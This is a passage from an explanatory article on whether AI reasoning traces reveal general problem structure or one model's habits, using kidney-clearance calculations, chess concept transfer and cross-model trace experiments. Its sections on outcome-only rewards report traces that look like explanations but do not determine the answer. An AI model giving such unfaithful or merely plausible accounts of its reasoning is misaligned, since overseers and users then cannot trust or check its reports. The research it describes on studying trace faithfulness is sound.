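# Whether the reasoning traces of AI models explain the problem or reflect the model that wrote them

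## What is the difference between explaining a problem and showing a model's habits?

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its chain of thought for a single problem is called a trace. Developers usually train models to write long traces with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a score determines which attempts become more likely in future.

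Reasoning traces look like explanations. In a typical trace, the model restates the question, picks a formula, works through the numbers and sometimes goes back to correct a step. Whether a reader can learn from the trace how problems of that kind work depends on whether its patterns are general or idiosyncratic. A general pattern is a relation that holds in the problem itself, so it also gives right answers in other cases of the same kind. An idiosyncratic pattern comes from one model's training or habits rather than from the problem. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) likewise distinguish general patterns in the underlying problem from patterns "esoteric to the LRM" (the large reasoning model), and they study the difference by giving one model's trace to other models.

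Some cases are awkward under these definitions, because a habit peculiar to one model can be correct, and many models can share a pattern that is wrong. A small medical calculation shows both cases.

### One patient and four traces

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. Doctors estimate the rate of clearance in order to set drug doses for patients with weak kidneys, and a common estimate is the Cockcroft-Gault formula. With weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, it has this form in *pyAKI* (2024), which describes a software package for classifying kidney injury:

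clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

A woman of 60 who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 gets (80 × 72) / (72 × 1.0) = 80, and the factor for women brings this down to 68. Suppose that four models each write a trace for her:

- The full-rule trace states the formula with the 0.85, inserts her figures and arrives at 68.
- The faulty trace does the same without the 0.85 and arrives at 80.
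- The bare-number trace consists of "68" and nothing else.
- The shorthand trace is correct, but it is a string of private abbreviations. The model that wrote it can turn the string into 68, and no other reader can.

### How a trace comes about

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, p(t_k | q, t_1, …, t_(k−1)), given the question q and the tokens written so far. A simple procedure then adds either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. This repeats until the trace t is complete, and the model then generates the answer y the same way, from p(y | q, t). When tokens are drawn at random, the same model can write a different trace for the same patient each time.

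Each token of the trace therefore becomes input for everything after it. Once the trace contains "× 0.85", 68 becomes a more likely answer than 80. But the question is also still in the input, and the model may already be likely to answer 68 before it writes any reasoning. In that case the formula doesn't produce the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes this possibility, in which anyone can check a detailed chain of reasoning but the chain has no causal link to the answer. It also describes the reverse, in which the answer depends heavily on steps too vague for an outsider to follow, as in the shorthand trace.

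Training does little to rule out either mismatch. The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives a typical reward of 1 if the model's answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. For many mathematical problems, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as simple but brittle, since a correct solution in an unexpected format can fail the comparison.

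The trace t does not appear in that reward. For the woman of 60, the full-rule, bare-number and shorthand traces all earn 1, and the faulty trace earns 0. Such training still produces long traces because they help. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that large-scale training of this type encourages extended chains of thought and substantially improves results on complex problems. But a trace can help the model that wrote it reach the right answer without informing anyone else. In a common version of the method, training compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the tokens of the better ones more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing. A stock phrase, a redundant check or a private abbreviation can therefore spread if it happens to appear in successful attempts. This is one plausible origin of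 idiosyncratic patterns, but we cannot infer from it alone how common they are.

Yu and colleagues trained small open models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored problems, to see how rewarding only the answer affects reasoning traces. In their main series, which used a model with three billion parameters, the answer came to depend less on the trace in 19 tasks. In 17, a second model became less able to work out the answer from the trace. Where traces ended up weak on both measures, the researchers could train the model to answer without a trace and lose almost no accuracy. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The models were far smaller than current commercial ones and had no earlier training of this kind, so the proportions may not hold for those models. But when the researchers added a term for either measure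 to the reward, traces improved and accuracy held steady, which suggests that the choice of reward caused much of the decline.

Some developers score the intermediate steps as well as the answer, and *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) lists reward models that do this among the main directions of recent work. Such a model could distinguish the full-rule trace from the bare number. Its score for the shorthand trace would depend on whether it can interpret the shorthand.

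### Raw traces and summaries

So far "trace" has meant the raw text that the model generates, but users of several closed models never see that text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, and newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe a similar arrangement, in which the full reasoning stays inside the system and users can request a summary.

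Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). OpenAI also shows only summaries and cites safety as its reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, while Anthropic cites preventing misuse. Models with downloadable weights are the exception. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss can return its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on to users.

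Summaries make it harder to tell general patterns from idiosyncratic ones. A summariser might turn the shorthand trace into a clean formula that any doctor could use, or it might drop the 0.85. A reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether its wording, order or mistakes come from the model that solved the problem or the one that summarised the trace. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas. That may be enough for someone who wants to learn a rule, but it is a poor basis for studying one model's habits, so Pal and colleagues took their traces from models with downloadable weights.

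### Four properties of an explanation

People may call an explanation good because it accurately reflects its origin, convinces them, is useful to others, or is correct. Researchers have separate terms for these qualities, and a trace can have any one of them without the other three.

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a trace reports what actually determined its writer's answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. That reasoning does not have to be good. If a model leaves out the 0.85 and its trace records exactly this calculation in private shorthand, the trace is faithful, even though it is wrong, unconvincing and useless to other models. An outsider also cannot tell whether a trace is faithful by reading it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language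 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. For example, a fluent paragraph might attribute the woman's result to mild dehydration, although nothing in her notes suggests it. The paragraph sounds like medicine, but it is false, played no part in the model's answer, and contains no step from which another reader could calculate a number. Agarwal and colleagues argue that demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes developers towards plausible explanations, which may make those explanations less faithful.

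**Transfer** concerns how other readers use a trace. The model that writes the trace is the provider, and a model that reads it and then answers is a receiver. A person can also be a receiver. Two measures of transfer are easily confused. Cross-model consistency is how often different receivers give the same answer, right or wrong, after reading the same trace. Transfer accuracy is how often receivers answer correctly after reading another model's trace. Suppose the provider gets 80 by leaving out the 0.85, but writes "take the weight in kilograms and add 8" in its trace. Receivers that follow this instruction all get 80, so their consistency is perfect and their transfer accuracy is zero. They agree even though the trace is medically absurd, false and unfaithful to how the provider got its answer.

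High transfer accuracy can also mislead when the trace contains the final answer, because a receiver can repeat it without working anything out. This is called answer leakage. For example, every receiver that reads the bare-number trace can copy the 68, so both measures reach 100 per cent even though the trace contains no reasoning.

**Truth about the problem** means that the trace contains a general pattern. A trace has only this property if the model settles on 68 from the question alone and then adds the correct formula in its private shorthand. The formula is true, and the same model could apply it to the next patient, but it did not determine the answer, and no one else can use it or find it convincing.

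The Cockcroft-Gault formula above gives the right answer to the problem as posed, but it only estimates kidney function, and *pyAKI* warns that it may be inaccurate depending on the patient's weight. Fuller versions of the calculation include a step for choosing which weight to use. *MedCalc-R1* (2026), a paper on training models for medical arithmetic, prints a trace for a 59-year-old woman who weighs 44 kg and has a creatinine of 4.2. The trace computes her body mass index, takes the smaller of her actual and ideal weights, applies the 0.85 factor and arrives at 10. It follows the correct rule but gets one detail wrong, giving her body mass index as 18.7 when her height and weight yield 18.5. The error doesn't change the final number.

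Of the four traces for the woman of 60, the faulty one should worry a reader most. It reads well, other models can follow it, and it may report exactly how the model that wrote it got to 80, but it explains the problem incorrectly.

### A second patient

One can test whether a trace contains a general pattern by applying it to a new problem of the same kind that the provider had not seen when it wrote the trace. For example, a man of 50 who weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 2.0 has a clearance of (90 × 80) / (72 × 2.0) = 50.

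The full-rule trace gives 50, and so does the shorthand trace if the model that wrote it applies it. The bare-number trace contains only the number 68. The faulty trace also gives 50, because the factor it omits applies only to women. Someone who tested only this man would conclude that the faulty rule is sound, and testing ten more men would make them more confident in that mistake.

A new case can distinguish two rules only if they give different answers on it. If the tester had drawn patients at random from a population that is half women, the chance of missing the fault would have been one half with one patient and about 3 per cent with five. For any woman, the faulty rule's answer is about 18 per cent too high (1 / 0.85), which is easy to see if someone checks.

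The original patient's weight of 72 cancels the 72 in the formula, and dividing by her creatinine of 1.0 changes nothing, so a trace that computed only (140 − age) × 0.85 would also get 68. For the man, the same rule without the 0.85 factor for women gives 90 instead of 50. Her case can therefore reveal a missing sex factor but not missing weight and creatinine, and the reverse is true of his. A woman with the man's age, weight and creatinine would reveal both errors. Her correct value is 42.5, but a trace that left out the sex factor would get 50, and one that left out weight and creatinine would get 76.5.

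Faults of this kind occur in real output. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) reproduces two programs that apply a different kidney formula, MDRD, to a 73-year-old man. One uses 0.942 as the factor for women instead of the correct 0.742. The other leaves the factor out, which the paper classes as a substantial error. Since the factor is 1 for men, both programs produce the same number, about 49.7, and checking the answer would reveal no fault in either. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) contains a written procedure for creatinine clearance that applies the weight adjustment for overweight patients to everybody. Tests on overweight patients would not reveal this fault.

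A correct trace may include steps that don't affect the answer in its own case. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a widely used set of medical calculations, includes a worked example for a 51-year-old man. The example compares his actual weight of 49 kg with his ideal weight of 54.16 kg and uses the smaller, which gives a result of 30.28. A trace without the comparison would have used 49 kg anyway and reached the same result.

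### Agreement and truth

Whether models share a pattern is separate from whether the pattern is true of the problem. A pattern is shared if other models already have it or adopt it when they read it. If several models had learned the formula without the 0.85, they would agree on 80 for the woman, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A wrong pattern that several models have in common is a shared error. Pal and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their approach: agreement between models may be a poor guide to what helps human readers if the models share a bias.

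Where the faulty trace belongs in the table depends on the models that receive it. Some may follow it and answer 80. Others may have learned the formula correctly and restore the missing 0.85, in which case the omission is peculiar to one model. Any model can repeat the bare number, but it fails as a general rule because it gives the wrong answer for the next patient. Comparing models with each other can determine a trace's row, but determining its column requires checking its results against correct answers, on cases where a wrong rule would give a wrong answer.

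| | True of the problem | Not true of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared by models** | Full-rule trace: receivers can apply it and get 68 for the woman and 50 for the man | Faulty trace, if other models also leave out the 0.85 (a shared error); bare-number trace, which any model can copy but which is wrong for the man |
| **Not shared by models** | Shorthand trace: gives 68 and 50, but only when its own writer applies it | Faulty trace, if other models put the 0.85 back |

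## Why does the answer matter for scientific discovery?

A doctor who needs a drug dose for the 60-year-old woman can use the figure of 68 wherever it came from, provided someone checks it. A researcher who wants to know how age, weight and sex affect the estimate needs the formula, because the figure can't be reused for other patients. Scientists want both results and concepts from AI models. A result is a statement that others can check, such as a number, a proof or a prediction. A concept is an idea that people can understand and reuse on other problems. Pal and colleagues were interested in concepts, and they argue that general patterns in traces could inspire new human insights.

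People can gain a concept without getting a result. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began by writing down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant sequence, and that the constant is n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). This brought him no closer to proving the theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences and polynomials at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

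AI models now make the opposite case common, in which people get a result without a concept.

### Why only the concept depends on the trace

The argument that general patterns matter for concepts but not for results has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A result is valuable if it is correct, and people can check that without knowing how the model found it.
2. A concept is valuable if people can apply it to further problems.
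3. Nobody has reason to expect right answers on further problems from an idiosyncratic pattern.
4. A scientist who wants to take a concept from a trace therefore needs the trace to contain a general pattern, while a scientist who wants only a result does not.

The conclusion covers only concepts that people take from a trace. They might instead find the concept in the finished proof, in follow-up experiments or inside the model's network, in which case a worthless trace would not matter. A general pattern is also not enough if no one else can read the trace, as with the shorthand one.

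One objection is that a verified proof or experiment makes the explanation unnecessary. This is largely right for proofs. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If a proof about all whole numbers passes this check, the statement holds for all of them, and the model's trace adds no certainty. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they don't need the trace for that either.

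Experiments provide less assurance. A laboratory could measure the woman's clearance and confirm the 68, but that wouldn't establish the right figure for a man of 50. A doctor who relies on a model's predictions for patients no one has measured needs some reason to think that the same rule applies to them. More measurements can supply part of that reason, and so can an explanation, if it is true.

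Even in mathematics, people disagree about how much a theorem is worth on its own. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration that calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. According to the signatories, solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that models will produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work, and that solutions will stop being a sign of understanding.

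Gowers has a Fields Medal too, but he declined to sign. He thinks mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value concepts as a means to that end, to those who mainly want concepts and value problems as the means. His disagreement doesn't refute the argument above, since mathematicians at both ends want concepts. But the loss is smaller for someone who mainly wants the problem solved, because they would still see a correct proof that nobody understands as a large gain.

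The objection applies to Gowers's own work. He leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by first understanding how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. He writes that this removes one of the main motivations for the work, but he still considers the understanding worth having for its own sake.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

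*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested whether people can learn a new concept from a machine that plays chess better than they do. The study used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

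The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge: something that helps with a task, contains nothing irrelevant, and can pass to another player who then uses it. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute for a position. To find such directions, they selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied this condition at every step t:

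v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ denotes the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. The condition means the concept is at least as present in the line AlphaZero chose as in the one it rejected. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy the condition, so the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size. This sets most entries to zero and removes irrelevant information.

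They first tried the method on ideas people already have names for. On test positions they had set aside, the condition held in 99 per cent of cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes and 76 per cent for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Strengthening a strategic vector inside the network could make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses the vector to choose moves.

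Most of the vectors from AlphaZero's own play were no use for teaching, because they encoded familiar ideas or applied to only one chess position. Schut and colleagues removed these in two stages.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less, so general practice could not account for the gain. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

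The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if its vector was easier to rebuild from the AlphaZero activations than from the human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts passed both filters.

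Four grandmasters, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800, then studied concepts from this set. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles seen in all |
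|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. Three players had 12 puzzles per phase and the fourth had 16. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player got only one more right. The study compared each player only with their own earlier score, on different puzzles, so some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles or from general familiarity with AlphaZero's style. The researchers had ruled out familiarity as an explanation for the student network's improvement, but not for the players'. Still, finding the right move in an unseen position is a harder test than rating how clear an explanation seems.

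One successful case shows what the players had to learn. In an opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero would have moved it further first, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn gave White a target to attack. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and comes out better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans for this concept in the first phase and two out of four in the last.

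A grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved taking space on the board while behind in material. He found AlphaZero's move in a position from the first phase, although he missed some of the finer points, but rejected its move in a position from the last phase. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to principles such as king safety, and that this concept may need more examples.

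In this study, the concepts came from AlphaZero's activations and the grandmasters learned them from positions and lines of moves, so no one read a reasoning trace. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can have knowledge that experts lack but can learn. It didn't test whether a large reasoning model's text contains such knowledge. The researchers also had to discard nearly everything they extracted before they showed anything to a person, whereas someone who reads a trace for new ideas usually has no such filter.

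### When the explanation is a program

Some systems avoid the question by searching for programs. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes short programs, a checker runs and scores each one, and the best go back to the model to build on. AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, applies a similar loop to longer programs. Pal and colleagues cite the FunSearch paper as a sign that models are reaching superhuman ability in science and mathematics.

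In such a system, the program that produces the result is also a complete account of how to produce it. Anyone can run it on a larger case, and the outcome doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the text. It doesn't matter how idiosyncratic the model's written reasoning was before the program, because the checker scores only what the program does.

That gives people a reusable method, although not always a concept. A reader can study a twenty-line program and see why it works. A long program that has been edited automatically many times may contain code that does nothing, and finding the idea in it can be a research project of its own. The score also covers only the cases that the checker tries, so a fault like the wrong sex factor in the kidney programs can go unnoticed. Researchers can use program search only where a computer can score the answer, which excludes many questions about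 why something happens.

### The AI-written proofs of 2026

Mathematics in 2026 offers many checked or checkable results from models, and experts have begun to report what they could learn from them.

The most favourable reports concern single results that a few specialists studied closely. In May, an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points in the plane that lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, nine outside mathematicians, including Gowers, verified the construction and wrote it up, and Will Sawin of Princeton then improved the result. Improving a result usually requires some understanding of why it works, so Sawin's contribution is better evidence of a reusable idea than praise. OpenAI's own *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the counterexample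 has inspired further developments in both fields.

The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes a case in which a reader could state the model's idea. Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, on the possible sizes of certain sets of sums. Rajagopal had proved a bound that grows exponentially, and Gowers asked for a better one. Rajagopal judged the model's first improvement a routine modification of his own work. A later attempt reduced the bound to polynomial growth, which is much slower. For example, 2 to the power of 20 is more than a million, while 20 cubed is 8,000. Rajagopal said the key step was to compress certain algebraic structures into a much smaller range of numbers while keeping the properties the proof needs. He called the idea "quite ingenious" and, as far as he could tell, original.

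Rajagopal was unusually well prepared to recognise what was new, because the model had built on his proof and used similar methods. His account shows that an expert can extract an idea from a model's mathematics, but a mathematician from a neighbouring field might have got much less from the same text.

Later releases were larger and left readers with more to do. In August, OpenAI published ten results, including advances on major open problems in group theory and Ramsey theory. According to the company's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean. For every solution, OpenAI also released a model's narration of its thinking, which may help readers but is not the raw trace.

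In a 166-page paper in September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that the paper contains little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give with a discovery. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, compared getting such results to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

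The October release was far larger still. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure, and each of these took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results have Lean versions. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* counts three early withdrawals, all of manuscripts without a Lean proof.

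Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that an AI result on the Riemann zeta function would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. His remark concerns the result's importance, and a mathematician could agree with it without having learned a new method from the proof.

People who tried to read the papers were less happy. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who looked up one of his favourite problems in the collection and found the paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it outright as a journal editor. Tom's Hardware relays researchers' complaints about nonsensical explanations and formulas, and questions whether mathematicians can build on results when they don't know how the model reached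 them. These are anecdotes from the first weeks after the release, and nobody has yet counted how many of the 722 manuscripts contain an idea that a specialist could reuse.

The complaints are also about manuscripts rather than reasoning traces. A model could reason in a way any specialist would recognise and then write it up badly, or it could find a proof through idiosyncratic reasoning and then write a clear paper about it. For the October results, OpenAI released only abridged summaries of the model's reasoning, and only for 10 of the 372 families. Outsiders can therefore study the proofs, but they can't check whether the reasoning behind most of them was general or idiosyncratic.

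Some mathematicians expect understanding to follow with time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to thousands of pages. He thinks that interpreting a model's proofs may also take many mathematicians working together, and he doesn't consider that a defect. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, argues that mathematicians can take communal pride in a language model's novel idea, and that these models could support their search for understanding. Both views are compatible with the declaration, whose signatories say that AI-conceived ideas would never come fully alive without mathematicians willing to develop them.

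The disagreement is mostly about whether people will have the time and the will to do this. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50 per cent more productive at mathematics with AI, even though AI can often do in minutes what would have taken hours. One reason the gain isn't larger, in dynomight's view, is that doing mathematics includes understanding it. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results, so it evidently expects the work of understanding them to continue well after publication.

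### What an idiosyncratic explanation would cost

Suppose ChatGPT had reached Rajagopal's improved bound by steps no one could follow, and Lean had accepted them. Rajagopal could still cite the polynomial bound and use it in other proofs. But he wouldn't have the idea of compressing the structures into a smaller range. To try the same approach on a related problem, he would have to give that problem to the model. If the model failed, he couldn't tell whether the approach didn't work there or the model had missed it.

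Rajagopal could be worse off with a readable explanation that reflected only the model's habits. Suppose the explanation attributed the improvement to a step that appears in many of the model's proofs but contributes nothing to this one. The bound would still be correct and Lean would still accept the proof, so no check of the result would expose the mistake. He might spend weeks applying that step to other problems before discovering that the bound doesn't depend on it.

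## Do models agree when they read the same trace?

Pal and colleagues tested whether traces reflect more than the model that wrote them. They measured how often five models gave the same answer after reading the same trace (cross-model consistency) and how often those answers were correct (transfer accuracy). Sharing a trace made the models agree far more often but had a smaller effect on accuracy, and some traces made the models that read them less accurate.

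### Five models and two sets of problems

All five models have downloadable weights, so the researchers could replace the reasoning a model would normally write with text they chose. Their short names for the models are NRR (1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), OpenT (7 billion), OSS (20 billion), QwQ (32 billion) and DAPO (32 billion). OSS is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can reason at low, medium or high effort. The researchers used low because it scored best on the medical problems.

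Pal and colleagues drew those 100 problems at random from MedCalc-Bench. In each one, the model reads a patient's notes and calculates a value such as creatinine clearance. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* divides the task into three parts: finding the right facts in the notes, recalling the formula and doing the arithmetic. A mistake in any part usually makes the answer wrong. Pal and colleagues also ran the models on the full data and found the same ranking, so the sample seems representative in that respect.

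The other 100 items covered 20 tasks in the style of Instruction Induction, a dataset in which a model sees a few input-output pairs and must state the instruction that connects them. The researchers added 12 new tasks to the original 24 to make the instructions more varied and complex. One new instruction is to find the Chinese zodiac animal in a list and square its position in the zodiac. If the list contains a rabbit, the fourth animal, the output is 16.

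Each answer in MedCalc-Bench is a number for one patient, and two models can agree on it for different reasons. In Instruction Induction the answer is a rule, so models that give the same answer are closer to agreeing about a general pattern.

### What the receivers read

A reasoning model writes its trace between two markers, one that opens the reasoning and one that closes it, and then gives its answer. Pal and colleagues filled the space between the markers in four ways:

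- **Empty trace:** the receiver gets no reasoning and answers from the question alone.
- **Own trace:** the receiver gets reasoning that it wrote itself. In one version it always chose the most probable next token, and in another it drew tokens at random from the more probable ones.
- **Transferred trace:** the receiver gets reasoning that another model wrote.
- **Ensembled trace:** the receiver gets reasoning that several models wrote together, one sentence at a time.

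The empty trace provides a baseline, since a receiver may answer 68 for the 60-year-old woman without any reasoning. The researchers compared each answer with this baseline to see whether the trace had corrected a wrong answer, made a right answer wrong, replaced one wrong answer with another or left the answer unchanged.

To limit answer leakage, the researchers asked another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to delete every sentence from the traces that directly gave the answer, result or conclusion. It had to leave all other sentences unchanged and add nothing. The researchers ran the experiment with both the full and the edited traces.

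For the medical items, they scored answers by exact match. Let y_i(x) be model i's answer to item x, y*(x) the reference answer, and N the number of items. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

accuracy of model i = (1/N) × Σ 1[y_i(x) = y*(x)]

consistency of models i and j = (1/N) × Σ 1[y_i(x) = y_j(x)]

Average consistency is the mean agreement between pairs of models. Only accuracy is calculated using the reference answer. Suppose that three of the five models answer 80 for the woman and two give the correct answer, 68. Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on 80 and one agrees on 68, so consistency is 40 per cent. Accuracy is also 40 per cent, but three of the four agreeing pairs agree on the wrong number.

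To measure accuracy on Instruction Induction, the researchers used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts as a language model represents them. Exact match would be too strict, since two instructions can describe the same rule in different words. BERTScore gives partial credit, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the instructions were right.

### How several models write one trace

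An ensembled trace needs two or more generators, which propose sentences, and an evaluator, which chooses between them. The procedure is:

1. Each generator reads the question and the trace so far, then writes three candidates for the next sentence, of at most 15 tokens each.
2. The evaluator computes how expected each candidate is, given the same text.
3. The most expected candidate becomes the next sentence of the trace.
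4. The generators read the extended trace and start again, until a candidate closes the reasoning or the trace reaches a maximum length.

The measure in the second step is perplexity. For a candidate of n tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(t_k | question, trace so far, t_1, …, t_(k−1)) )

Perplexity is 2 if the evaluator gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. The lowest possible value is 1, when the evaluator gives every token a probability of 1.

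This procedure should remove some idiosyncratic patterns. A different model will usually assign a low probability to one generator's private abbreviation, so the evaluator will select a candidate in ordinary language. But the evaluator can also reject a correct sentence because it assigns that sentence a low probability. Suppose the trace for the woman has reached 80, and the evaluator learned the formula without the 0.85. One candidate multiplies by 0.85 because she is a woman, and its tokens each have a probability of 0.2. The other gives 80 as the clearance, and its tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Their perplexities are 5 and 2, so the evaluator keeps the second candidate, which is wrong, even though one generator applied the right rule.

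Averaging over tokens can also make the evaluator choose a sentence even though it assigns a very low probability to the one important number in it, because the words around that number are predictable. For example, a sentence with fourteen tokens at probability 0.9 and one at 0.01 has a perplexity of about 1.5, so the evaluator chooses it over a sentence with fifteen tokens at 0.6, which has a perplexity of about 1.67.

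Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a more extreme version of this for models that copy strings of 0s and 1s. If a common type of language model copies some very long string correctly and with confidence, there must be another long string that it copies wrongly, even though its perplexity for the correct copy is almost as low as for the first string. They saw the same trend when they asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to copy a row of 0s that ended in a single 1. The proof shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee a correct output, but it depends on long strings, so it doesn't carry over directly to sentences of 15 tokens.

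Pal and colleagues tested three ensembles. In the first, QwQ and DAPO wrote candidates and OSS chose between them. In the second, QwQ and OSS wrote and DAPO chose. In the third, QwQ and OpenT wrote and OSS chose.

### Agreement rose more than accuracy

Sharing a trace raised average consistency from 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent on MedCalc-Bench, and from 54 per cent to 62 per cent on Instruction Induction. Both transferred and ensembled traces increased agreement, though the size of the effect varied a good deal depending on the models.

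Two different models that read the same trace can agree more often than one model that reads two of its own. Pal and colleagues had each model write one trace by always choosing the most probable token and another by random sampling. Depending on the model, these two traces led it to the same answer on only about 20 to 50 per cent of the medical items, which is below the 66 per cent agreement between models. That higher agreement is good evidence that receivers use what is in the trace, since they would otherwise answer much as they do without it, but they might be using a formula, a number or a mistake.

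The accuracy figures are less impressive. The table shows the share of medical items each receiver answered correctly after o4-mini removed the stated answers from the traces. For ensembles, the evaluator is listed after the slash.

| Trace | NRR | OpenT | OSS | QwQ | DAPO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Receiver's own (most probable tokens) | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
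| From NRR | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
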